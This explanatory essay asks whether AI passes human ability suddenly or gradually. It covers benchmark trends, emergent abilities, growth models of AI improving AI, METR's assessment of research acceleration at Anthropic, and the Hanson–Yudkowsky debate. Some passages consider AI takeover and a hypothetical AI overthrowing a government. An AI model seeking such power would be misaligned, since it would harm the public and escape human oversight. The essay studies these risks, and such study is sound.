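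AI crossed the human range unusually quickly at labelling photographs, partly because few people practise the task. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), the beginner level comes from five people, who mislabelled a median of 19% of pictures when allowed five guesses. The top human level comes from the better of two trained annotators, who mislabelled 5.1%. AI's error rate fell from 15.3% in 2012 to 4.5% in 2015. If thousands of professionals had spent their lives competing at this task, the best might have been much better, and AI might have needed longer to catch up.

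The time AI takes to pass people depends on how much human ability varies and on how fast AI methods and hardware are improving, so it matters when the work began. Chess programmers started with the computers of the 1950s and spent decades waiting for faster ones. Image recognition went from beginner to trained level during the years when deep learning was advancing rapidly.

Language models have moved through the human range much faster than chess programs did, and in many subjects at once. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* used technical and scientific tests to place people and AI models on one scale. The trend line for the best models passed the level of average people in December 2022, educated people from other fields in February 2024, and experts in May 2025.

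Average people scored 0.55 on this scale, experts 2.54 and top performers 4.53. Top performers were as far above experts as experts were above average people, which doesn't fit Yudkowsky's claim that the human range is narrow. But most groups had only two to four scores, and top performers had two, one of them from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The researchers also removed 8 of the 38 benchmarks because they were easy for people and hard for AI. When the researchers put those benchmarks back, average people appeared more capable than experts.

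### Why the same progress can look smooth or sudden

Suppose an AI must get all 100 steps of a task right. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the task about 0.003% of the time (0.9¹⁰⁰). The table gives the chance of success for tasks of different lengths.

| Reliability per step | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Almost 0 |
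| 99% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The error rate per step falls tenfold from each row to the next. Progress on single steps seems to be slowing, since the first improvement raises the success rate by 9 percentage points and the second by only 0.9. On the 100-step task, however, the same two improvements take the AI from almost certain failure to fairly reliable success. The length of task that the AI completes half the time grows steadily, from about 7 steps to 69 and then 693.

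Whether a past technology counts as a sudden jump also depends on how progress is measured and which earlier trend it is compared with. The first transatlantic telegraph was a huge jump for short messages, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The size of the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend for ships if that trend was linear or exponential, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if it was hyperbolic, which seems to fit the earlier data better.

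*Performance Trends in AI* (2017) corrected a claim that progress in image recognition was slowing. Progress had appeared to slow because accuracy was nearing its ceiling, as MMLU scores later did. On a logarithmic scale, the error rate fell roughly steadily from 2010 to 2016, apart from a sharper drop in 2012, when deep learning arrived.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues reported that language models gain some abilities suddenly as they get larger. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Performance stays close to random guessing until models reach a certain size, then rises well above chance. They listed 137 such abilities.

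Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. If a model gets credit only when its whole answer is correct, its score behaves like the 100-step column in the table. With a measure that gives partial credit, such as the probability the model assigns to each correct word, many of the jumps turn into smooth curves. But someone who needs the whole answer still sees a sudden change in what the model can do for them.

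More recent work suggests that some jumps are real. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, conclude that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not all. For instance, when researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points, the results can fall into two clusters, one with the ability and one without. The average over the runs then rises gradually even though individual models jump. Berti and colleagues also argue that the shape of a curve can't settle whether a jump is real, and that researchers should look for a new mechanism inside the model. They say nobody has yet tested most of the 137 abilities this way.

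*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at about the same point in training. Because the measures are continuous, the changes can't be artefacts of all-or-nothing scoring. But they happened during the training of small models, so they don't show that a large model would suddenly pass people at something important. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described it as contested whether emergent abilities appear suddenly.

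### Jumps in ordinary work

Evidence from ordinary jobs suggests that AI improves gradually. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) examined whether AI progress suddenly makes a narrow set of tasks possible (a crashing wave) or improves performance on most tasks at once (a rising tide). In the study, 41 language models attempted about 12,000 examples of text-based work tasks, and people with experience of each job judged whether a manager would accept the results without edits.

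They found mainly a rising tide. Across all the models the success rate was 60%, and making a task ten times as long lowered it by only 6.6 percentage points. If a task ten times as long were like ten of the shorter tasks in a row, success would fall from 60% to 0.6% (0.6¹⁰). Errors apparently matter less in real work than in the 100-step example, perhaps because a long report can contain a few weak sentences and still be acceptable. Larger models also outperformed smaller ones mainly on short tasks, which is the opposite of what we would expect if size suddenly made long tasks possible.

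Mertens and colleagues also report that success rates rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year, while the length of task that models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. The second figure seems to show much faster progress, but the two are consistent because task length has little effect on success. Doubling a task's length lowers the success rate by about 2 points, so a gain of 8 to 10 points offsets four or five doublings.

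The study has its own selection problem. The researchers used GPT-4 to choose tasks on which a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%, so they left out work that AI can't help with. Their data on frontier models also end in the third quarter of 2025.

### The record since 2023

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tests them on tasks where a mistake usually lowers the score more. It estimates each model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs, and AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196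 days over the whole period since 2019.

Growth in AI's time horizon has accelerated greatly, whatever share of that AI itself caused, but the horizon did not jump. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. That is 3.4 times the horizon of GPT-5, released six months earlier, whereas doubling every 89 days would have produced about a fourfold increase. The comparison is rough because a METR correction in March 2026 lowered recent values by up to 20%.

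METR might not be able to detect a jump now, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human completion times come from professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model's time horizon in law or biology could be quite different.

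The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score and has no such upper limit. Scores rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth became about 90% faster after April 2024, reaching about 15 points a year. The gain from GPT-5 to Astra works out at about 16 points a year, so growth has been steady since it sped up in 2024. However, a combined score may hide a jump on a single benchmark.

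Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, may have made such a jump. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best system solved about 5%. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43. We also can't tell from two scores whether progress between them was smooth. Even if AI improved steadily, scores would rise fastest in the middle, when many problems were just within reach.

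Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. In the ARC Prize Foundation's results, the best AI score was 0.5% at launch in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test). Astra also scored 99.9% that day on a different harness with memory features designed by OpenAI, so the difference between its two scores doesn't show progress over time.

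Going from almost zero to 62.7% in under six months is sudden by any ordinary standard. The rise looks smoother when measured by the odds of success, which are 1 to 199 for a score of 0.5%. The odds grew about 86-fold from March to July and nearly fourfold from July to September, so they roughly tripled each month in both periods. Three scores are too few to establish a trend, and nobody has shown that odds are the right measure, but the scores do show that an extremely fast rise can be continuous.

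### Passing people at different times

None of these measures gives a single date on which AI passes people. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) found that AI passed human experts between 2023 and 2026 on tests of graduate-level science, competition mathematics, programming and structured medical diagnosis. They thought people still had decisive advantages in long tasks, truly new problems, learning from few examples and knowing the limits of their own knowledge. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found AI within 6 points of people at using a computer, while robots succeeded at only 12% of household tasks.

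This unevenness fits Kelly's view that intelligence has no single scale, and it favours a gradual crossing. But it could make the replacement of human workers more sudden. An AI that does a whole job alone has to be good enough at every part of it, so by the time its weakest skill is adequate, it may be far better than people at the rest. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars, which might be much better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough to drive everywhere.

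AI Impacts argues that new technology can usually work alongside people before it replaces them. If an AI writes good code but misunderstands what the customer wants, a programmer can work out the requirements and still use the AI to write the code. Companies then get much of the benefit early, so the final improvement adds less. This works only while a person can supply the missing skill without slowing the AI down too much. If the AI does a week's work in an hour but needs a day of human checking, removing the need for checking would suddenly make the work many times faster.

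## Whether AI that improves AI produces a jump

People did nearly all the research behind the trends described so far, and they didn't become better researchers as the technology improved. If AI takes over the research, each improvement also gives the next project a better researcher. Progress might then speed up far more than past trends suggest. How much depends on whether AI gets better at research faster than the research gets harder.

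Bostrom's ratio of effort to difficulty expresses this. He called the effort optimisation power and the difficulty recalcitrance:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

When AI helps with its own development, optimisation power (the effort put into improving it) rises. But recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving it further) can rise too, because researchers tend to make the easy improvements first. If effort quadruples while difficulty doubles, AI improves twice as fast, but if both quadruple, it improves no faster than before, even if AI does all the work.

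In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argued that whether AI that improves AI produces a jump depends on the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much extra intellectual ability you get by putting intellectual work into making better minds. He leaned towards high returns but treated their size as an open problem. He proposed that each side write down the returns it expected and say which possibilities history had already ruled out, using evidence such as human evolution, chess programs and the steady improvement of computer chips.

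Thorstad's figures on chip research suggest that returns diminish quickly, but they come from human engineers, who thought no faster in 2014 than in 1971. If the engineers had been programs running on the chips they designed, each new chip would have sped them up. Nobody knows how much of the decline in research productivity this would have offset, so it is hard to predict from the history of chips whether AI that improves AI would produce a jump.

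### A model of the loop

Economists have a standard way to describe research in which ideas get harder to find, and several recent papers apply it to AI. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains the version that follows. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much research a fixed number of chips can do, and let L be the total research effort. Then

growth rate of A ∝ L^λ × A^(−β)

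The exponent λ measures the return to effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the progress, but λ is usually lower because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A, and

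growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β. If they are equal, growth is steady, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down even though the loop is complete. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens when the first doubling takes 12 months.

| λ − β | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
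|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 1.19 times | 57 months | About 295 months |
| 0 | The same | 12 months | 120 months |
| 0.25 | 0.84 times | 2.5 months | About 62 months |
| 1 | Half | 17 hours | About 24 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If each later doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the one before, all ten take just over five years, and people have time to notice that progress is speeding up. If each takes half as long as the one before, the first five take 23 months and the last five take about three weeks. Most people would call that a sudden jump, although the software passes through every level in between.

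The last row is also an extreme case, because λ is at most 1 in this model and β is above zero, so λ − β can approach 1 but never reach it. Doubling times would halve only if researchers never duplicated work and ideas never got harder to find. But the model counts only efficiency, so the number of AI researchers grows without any of them becoming more intelligent. Ord calls this a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion, and considers it something of a lower bound because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

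### Limits on how fast the loop can turn

If the doublings in the last two rows continued without limit, A would become infinite after about 75 months in one case and 24 in the other. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. A model can describe a real process well for years and then stop fitting as the process approaches a limit.

He also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. Suppose A grows at a rate of A × log A per year. If it starts at 2, it reaches about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three, but it remains finite at every later date. The usual model can't produce such growth because it assumes the growth rate depends on a fixed power of A. Researchers who use that model may therefore expect a vertical rise only because of the equation they chose.

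A vertical rise also requires the time for one trip around the loop, which Ord calls the generation time, to shrink rapidly towards zero. On each trip, developers have to design a new system, train it, test it and put it to work on the next one. Suppose each trip doubles A and the doubling times halve as before, but no trip can take less than a month. The first ten doublings then take 28.5 months instead of 24. The next ten take another ten months, whereas without the limit all the remaining doublings would fit into 17 hours.

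If each generation of AI takes some minimum time to produce, growth is less explosive, but progress could come in larger jumps. If training always takes a month while the AI systems doing the research keep getting better, each new system may be ten or a hundred times as good as the last. AI could then skip intermediate levels of ability even if the rate of research rose smoothly. Ord mentions larger jumps between models as one of the dangers of recursive self-improvement, since society would lose the chance to learn from the systems in between.

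### AI that is mediocre at research

In his 2018 article, Christiano responded to the classic picture of an intelligence explosion by arguing that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. A company will use a system that makes its staff 5% faster, then one that makes them 20% faster, rather than wait for a perfect AI researcher, so there is no single moment when AI starts improving AI.

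This argument is persuasive about how the loop begins, but research can still speed up abruptly later. Suppose AI can do a share s of research work in almost no time, and people concentrate on the rest. Research then goes 1/(1 − s) times as fast. Automating half the work makes it twice as fast, automating 90% ten times as fast, and automating 99% a hundred times as fast. If the share rises from zero by ten percentage points a year, research speed takes five years to double at first, but only one year to double when the share goes from 80% to 90%. In practice, AI's own working time and the wait for experiments would limit the speed near the end.

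In a 2023 Open Philanthropy report, Davidson estimates that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of the work to being able to do all of it. His compute-centric model measures AI by effective compute, which is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software, and he estimates how much AI needs at each of those two points. Companies increase effective compute by buying more chips and improving their software. AI speeds up research on both as it takes over more tasks, but the tasks it can't yet do limit the speedup. The three-year estimate therefore reflects heavy spending as well as self-improvement.

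Everything in his model changes smoothly, so it could not have predicted a discontinuity. Its short takeoff is evidence that a continuous crossing can be fast, but not against a missing idea of the kind Byrnes has in mind.

Davidson later studied the software loop separately at Forethought, a research organisation. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), he and Tom Houlden considered what would happen once AI had fully automated AI research, with no increase in the number of chips. They thought it about 60% likely that the loop would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and only about 20% likely that it would compress more than ten. These estimates are judgments based on uncertain inputs, including a range for λ/β that extends below 1. They suggest a large burst of progress that ends, and three years' progress might not take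 AI from human level to superintelligence.

### Compute, experiments and data

The simple model assumes that research needs only thinking. AI researchers also need chips to train models that test their ideas, and better software does not increase the number of chips. We can include this limit by making research effort depend on both AI labour and experiments, with a weight α on labour. If the number of experiments is fixed, the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(αλ − β).

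Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.75. If only labour matters, the exponent λ − β is 0.25, so progress accelerates and ten doublings take about five years. If labour and experiments have equal weight, the exponent falls to 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so progress slows and ten doublings take almost 25 years. The AI researchers are equally clever in both cases, and the slowdown comes from a shortage of experiments.

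However, more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. If the number of experiments grows in proportion to A, the exponent goes back to 0.25 and growth accelerates again. But this works only if small experiments are informative. If researchers have to test ideas on models as large as the best current ones, and those models keep getting larger, better software may not allow many more tests. One of the main disagreements between the two sides should therefore be about how much researchers can learn about large models from small experiments.

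A lack of data could also slow the loop of AI improving AI. In mathematics and programming, AI can produce its own practice problems and have software check the answers. It can't learn as easily whether a business plan or a treaty would work. Self-improvement might therefore make AI far better than people in subjects with quick, reliable checks before it helps much in others.

Mathematics is also Christiano's main example of what might happen next. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argues that AI brought more mathematical advances in October 2026 than the previous decade had, and asks what would follow if the same happened in machine learning. He accepts that machine learning is messier and more limited by compute, but points out that the field gets much more money and attention because AI companies are trying to automate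 it.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. In a May review, METR (2026) had concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. By Christiano's argument, this partial acceleration should come first.

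Anthropic then let METR examine its internal data from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's findings at length (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). METR saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and figures for how much code the whole company and some research teams produced. It also held about 15 interviews with important staff.

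METR's main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). From all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic appeared to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

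Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR also considered hiring, new data and a research breakthrough, and thought these might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though it stressed that the estimate is very uncertain.

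Taken at face value, the two estimates imply that Anthropic is progressing at 2.0 times its old rate and that AI supplies 0.8 of the extra 1.0. Without AI's help, the rate would be about 1.2, so AI accounts for 40% of current progress. Bostrom's crossover comes when a system's own work drives most of its improvement, so on these numbers Anthropic has not quite reached it. AI's share would be 53% if the true speed-up were 3, but only 18% if it were 1.3. METR's range therefore includes both a feedback loop that has passed the crossover and one that is still fairly weak.

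People also still direct the work. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Rodriguez quotes a researcher who described colleagues finding promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which ones worked.

### Individual productivity and company progress

In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the figure they gave for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Staff gave them quickly, and making one person faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

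If research effort really had risen 12-fold while progress had only doubled, λ in the growth model would be about 0.28, because 12^0.28 is about 2. The loop would then accelerate only if β were below 0.28, meaning that ideas were getting harder to find quite slowly. If staff were exaggerating and effort had risen only fourfold, λ would be 0.5. Other things also changed during the year, so this is not a real measurement of λ. But the more we trust the staff's claims about their productivity, the lower the return to effort must be, and the weaker the case for an explosion becomes.

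### Doubts about the estimate

Ord read the test scores differently. As Rodriguez explains it, Anthropic trained Mythos in a much larger run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off gain. If we allow for that gain, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. On this reading, the modest jump came more from training a bigger model than from self-improvement.

Anthropic's unreleased models help distinguish the two readings. Zvi accepts that someone looking at just the public models could see only a single step up at Mythos. But METR also had scores for three later models, which finished training between July and October. With these included, the faster progress appears to continue after Mythos, as we would expect if the loop were responsible, but a few models over a few months can't settle the question.

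Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that METR did not rely mainly on the test scores, which are just the part of its evidence that Anthropic did not remove. METR had submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says the redacted material made it take the twofold estimate more seriously. That is a reason to give the estimate some more weight, but outsiders can't check how good the redacted evidence is.

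Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing what was driving the speed-up would be commercially harmful and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but they also mean the public will probably see less of the evidence for a strong loop as that evidence gets better.

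METR depends on Anthropic for access, although it doesn't take payment from AI companies. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that one of the assessment's co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its rules so that staff in this position must withdraw. These ties might make METR reluctant to embarrass Anthropic, but it isn't clear that they would raise its estimate. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR in fact concluded that Anthropic's public August risk report had understated the acceleration.

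The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress in messier work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look faster by comparison. Anthropic's acceleration is smaller when METR compares Anthropic's models with those of other companies, which suggests that Anthropic may partly have been catching up.

The index could also understate AI's progress. Rodriguez notes that AI's scores on mathematics tests have not been rising much faster than before, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, tried to check METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

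### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's estimates rose during the autumn. The safety document released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, called a system card, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and the card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer internal models. The three figures overlap too much to show that the loop itself strengthened between September and November. They are successive estimates of much the same change, each with more data.

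The exact speedup matters because Anthropic had committed to having stronger security and closer monitoring in place by the time AI enabled it to make two years of progress in one. In August it said publicly that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Rodriguez reports that METR got 1.97 when it analysed Anthropic's private numbers. The confidence interval is too wide to distinguish that from two.

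According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed this line. It based this claim on the current rate of progress and what it expects from its next models. McCandlish had promised a separate report with Anthropic's analysis of the acceleration and its position under its safety policy.

### A faster pace and a growing pace

AI that improves AI leads to an explosion only if each round of better AI raises the rate of progress further. A better tool can instead double researchers' speed once and leave it there, as email or programming software might have done.

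In Rodriguez's description of this, two years of progress at the old rate would take one year, the next two would take six months, then three months, then six weeks, for a total of eight years of progress in 22.5 months. This is the halving case in the table, which requires nearly perfect returns to effort and ideas that hardly get harder to find. METR thought the speed-up might be increasing and could not rule out much faster progress within six months, but it did not forecast such a sequence.

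It also looked for limits on algorithms, data, training compute and experiments, and saw no evidence that any of them would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This weakens the case for an early slowdown. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more information, and says it isn't confident in the conclusion. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind it. And a lack of bottlenecks over one year is weak evidence about a loop that would need several more doublings to reach superintelligence.

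### Evidence from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's own research, published later in November, found a much weaker effect. Mother Jones reports that on a measure similar to METR's main one, OpenAI's models were improving only slightly faster than before. Yet OpenAI's staff clearly found AI useful, and many used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of it a day. OpenAI also released more detailed data than METR could, so outsiders can examine its result more closely.

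OpenAI's result is the best evidence so far that heavy use of AI in research doesn't automatically produce a strong feedback loop. Anthropic may use AI more effectively in its research, or it may have been catching up with OpenAI. But if AI assistance reliably doubled the rate of progress, we would expect OpenAI to have gained more than a little from it, since it has comparable models and a great deal of money.

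Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google work with AI, he finds that it completes much shorter tasks than METR's time horizons or the *AI 2027* scenario would suggest. The length of task that AI completed 80% of the time at OpenAI also grew far more slowly from June to October than either had predicted. He thinks benchmark designers favour clear-cut tasks because a computer can grade them.

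This is a serious problem for forecasts that extrapolate a trend in test scores to superintelligence. If AI gets better at well-defined tasks but people still have to choose the problems and notice when an experiment has gone wrong, those human steps will increasingly limit the pace of research. Naam's data are weaker evidence about Anthropic, which had not released comparable information. Four months is also a short time to judge a trend. And if AI did learn to handle the less well-defined work, research could speed up sharply, as in the step from 90% to 99% automation.

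### How forecasters reacted

The AI Futures Project published the *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises it, coding agents would substantially speed up AI research in 2027, causing an intelligence explosion that would pass human level in the middle of that year and reach superintelligence by early 2028. Some of the scenario's authors later moved their forecasts back. Eli Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI researcher, one that can take over AI research, moved to roughly 2030.

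He moved it to 2027 after METR's assessment, as Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The AI Futures Project now thinks such a system will likely arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Its forecasters give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They say that if METR is right, AI's speedup of research is five months ahead of the original scenario. Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance that benchmark trends and other signs would accelerate as they did.

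Other forecasters moved in the same direction. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies risks from AI, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and said he had been seriously wrong. Shlegeris now puts the chance that AI companies build superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Zvi changed his mind less, because he had already believed what the companies said about their own progress. He thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat below 50%.

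These changes do not independently confirm METR's result. The forecasters belong to a fairly small community, and the same partly hidden assessment was the biggest influence on the AI Futures update. Their surprise is still informative, because they had thought hard about the loop and expected it to be weaker by now. But shorter forecasts from many people who trust the assessment are not enough reason for someone who doubts it to be persuaded.

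### Whether Christiano has given up on continuity

Christiano's change of view attracted particular attention because he had long defended slow takeoff. In the interview that Zvi discusses, he said there was a reasonable chance that AI would be much better than people at almost everything within a year. In the lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he described a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He said much of this risk came later in that period, but some fell within the next six to twelve months.

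Christiano says AI progress has already sped up, and he expects it to speed up further as AI automates more research. According to BetaKit, he extrapolated from progress since 2018 to suggest that in four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best people at everything. He also thought it reasonably likely that progress would continue for another ten years before slowing down. These forecasts describe a steep but continuous rise through intermediate levels, in which AI that is mediocre at research leads to AI that is very good at it.

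A crossing within a year could even count as slow by the economic test he proposed in 2018. Suppose world output grows by only 3% in the first year and 5% in the second, because companies need time to put superintelligence to use, then by 30% in the third and 50% in the fourth. Output has doubled over four years (1.03 × 1.05 × 1.30 × 1.50 is about 2.1). If it then doubles in the fifth year alone, the four-year doubling came first, as slow takeoff requires.

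If AI overthrew a government during the first year, there might never be a four-year doubling, and the takeoff would count as fast by Christiano's test. But Christiano had never ruled out a fast takeoff. His view of how soon superintelligence could arrive has clearly changed. Zvi remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano's picture is very close to the one he might have given in 2016.

The shorter timescale removes much of the reassurance people took from Christiano's earlier view. A slow takeoff was supposed to give the world years of obvious economic change before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. If AI goes from a useful research assistant to superintelligence in twelve months, it can pass through every intermediate level while world output hardly changes. Christiano now worries that the methods companies and governments use to assess risk are too immature to detect when things start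 to go wrong.

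## Arguments that the gap is crossed in a decentralised way

In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that the crossing could be fast without having a single winner, because each firm's advances would help the others. The 2013 book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* collects the debate, which began in blog posts in 2008 and continued in person in 2011 and in later posts.

Hanson expected AI to far surpass people. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the debate's predictions, quotes a later post in which he wrote that "future superintelligences will exist". According to Yudkowsky, Hanson also extrapolated from past accelerations in economic growth to an economy that doubles every month, or grows about 4,000-fold in a year.

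Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether one project would cross the gap alone. Hanson saw a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky put the chance at over 10%. Caplan sided with Hanson on this point only, since he doubted that AI would cross the gap at all.

### Hanson's case

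Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It finds a set of tools that help improve one another, improves them in secret, and plans to stop only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had any chance. He said that tools often improve each other for a while, but these bursts of improvement usually end quickly, and at most three in human history have changed the growth rate of the world economy.

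The closest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Engelbart had seen the future of computing more clearly than almost anyone, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which accumulate as a large community builds and uses the tools.

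Hanson's broader argument has three premises. The first is that recent leaps in growth didn't give anyone control of the world. The earliest form of life seems to have eliminated every other form, and humans displaced chimpanzees, but the gains from farming and industry were spread much more evenly. He thought this was mainly because information had become harder to keep secret. A farmer's neighbours can see what he plants, and an engineer can take a rival's machine apart to learn how it works.

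Two of these four events had a single winner, so the argument depends on the later ones being better guides to AI. A decentralised crossing could also leave most people behind, just as farmers displaced hunters even though nobody owned farming.

Hanson's second premise is that ability comes from many pieces of knowledge more than from one brilliant design. He admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered facts about the world into a database by hand. In a later post, quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he wrote that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to use old methods more vigorously. If he is right, a small team can't leap ahead with one discovery, because it would still lack nearly all the other knowledge it needs.

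The third premise is that specialised firms that trade with each other will outpace an isolated project. Hanson listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. For instance, if firms buy inputs from each other, the winner's suppliers gain too, and if information leaks, rivals copy whatever works.

Suppose a secret project does 5% of the world's AI research. If it can't use anyone else's results, its staff must be 19 times as productive as outsiders to keep up with the other 95%. But if it reads everything its rivals publish and publishes nothing itself, it can draw on all of the world's AI research, while they can draw on 95%. Hanson's premise is therefore much stronger against a project that can't use others' results than against one that only withholds its own. Even the latter would have only a small advantage, though, unless its own discoveries made its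 later research much faster.

### Yudkowsky's answers

Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on Hanson's list and added some of his own, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought that recursivity and the advantage past wins give in later rounds explained why human brains, unlike Engelbart, had taken over the world.

He therefore rejected Hanson's precedents. He said farming set too low a standard and the first self-copying molecule was a better comparison. That molecule had no partners to trade with, and everything alive today descends from it. Humans didn't get their abilities by trading with other apes either.

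Yudkowsky also argued that one AI could improve all its parts at once. Farmers and engineers improved their tools, but their brains stayed much the same. An AI that could rewrite its own code could also improve whatever was doing the rewriting. He accepted that smaller changes would have smaller effects. If the next big invention were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, he could believe that the economy would end up doubling only about every seven years.

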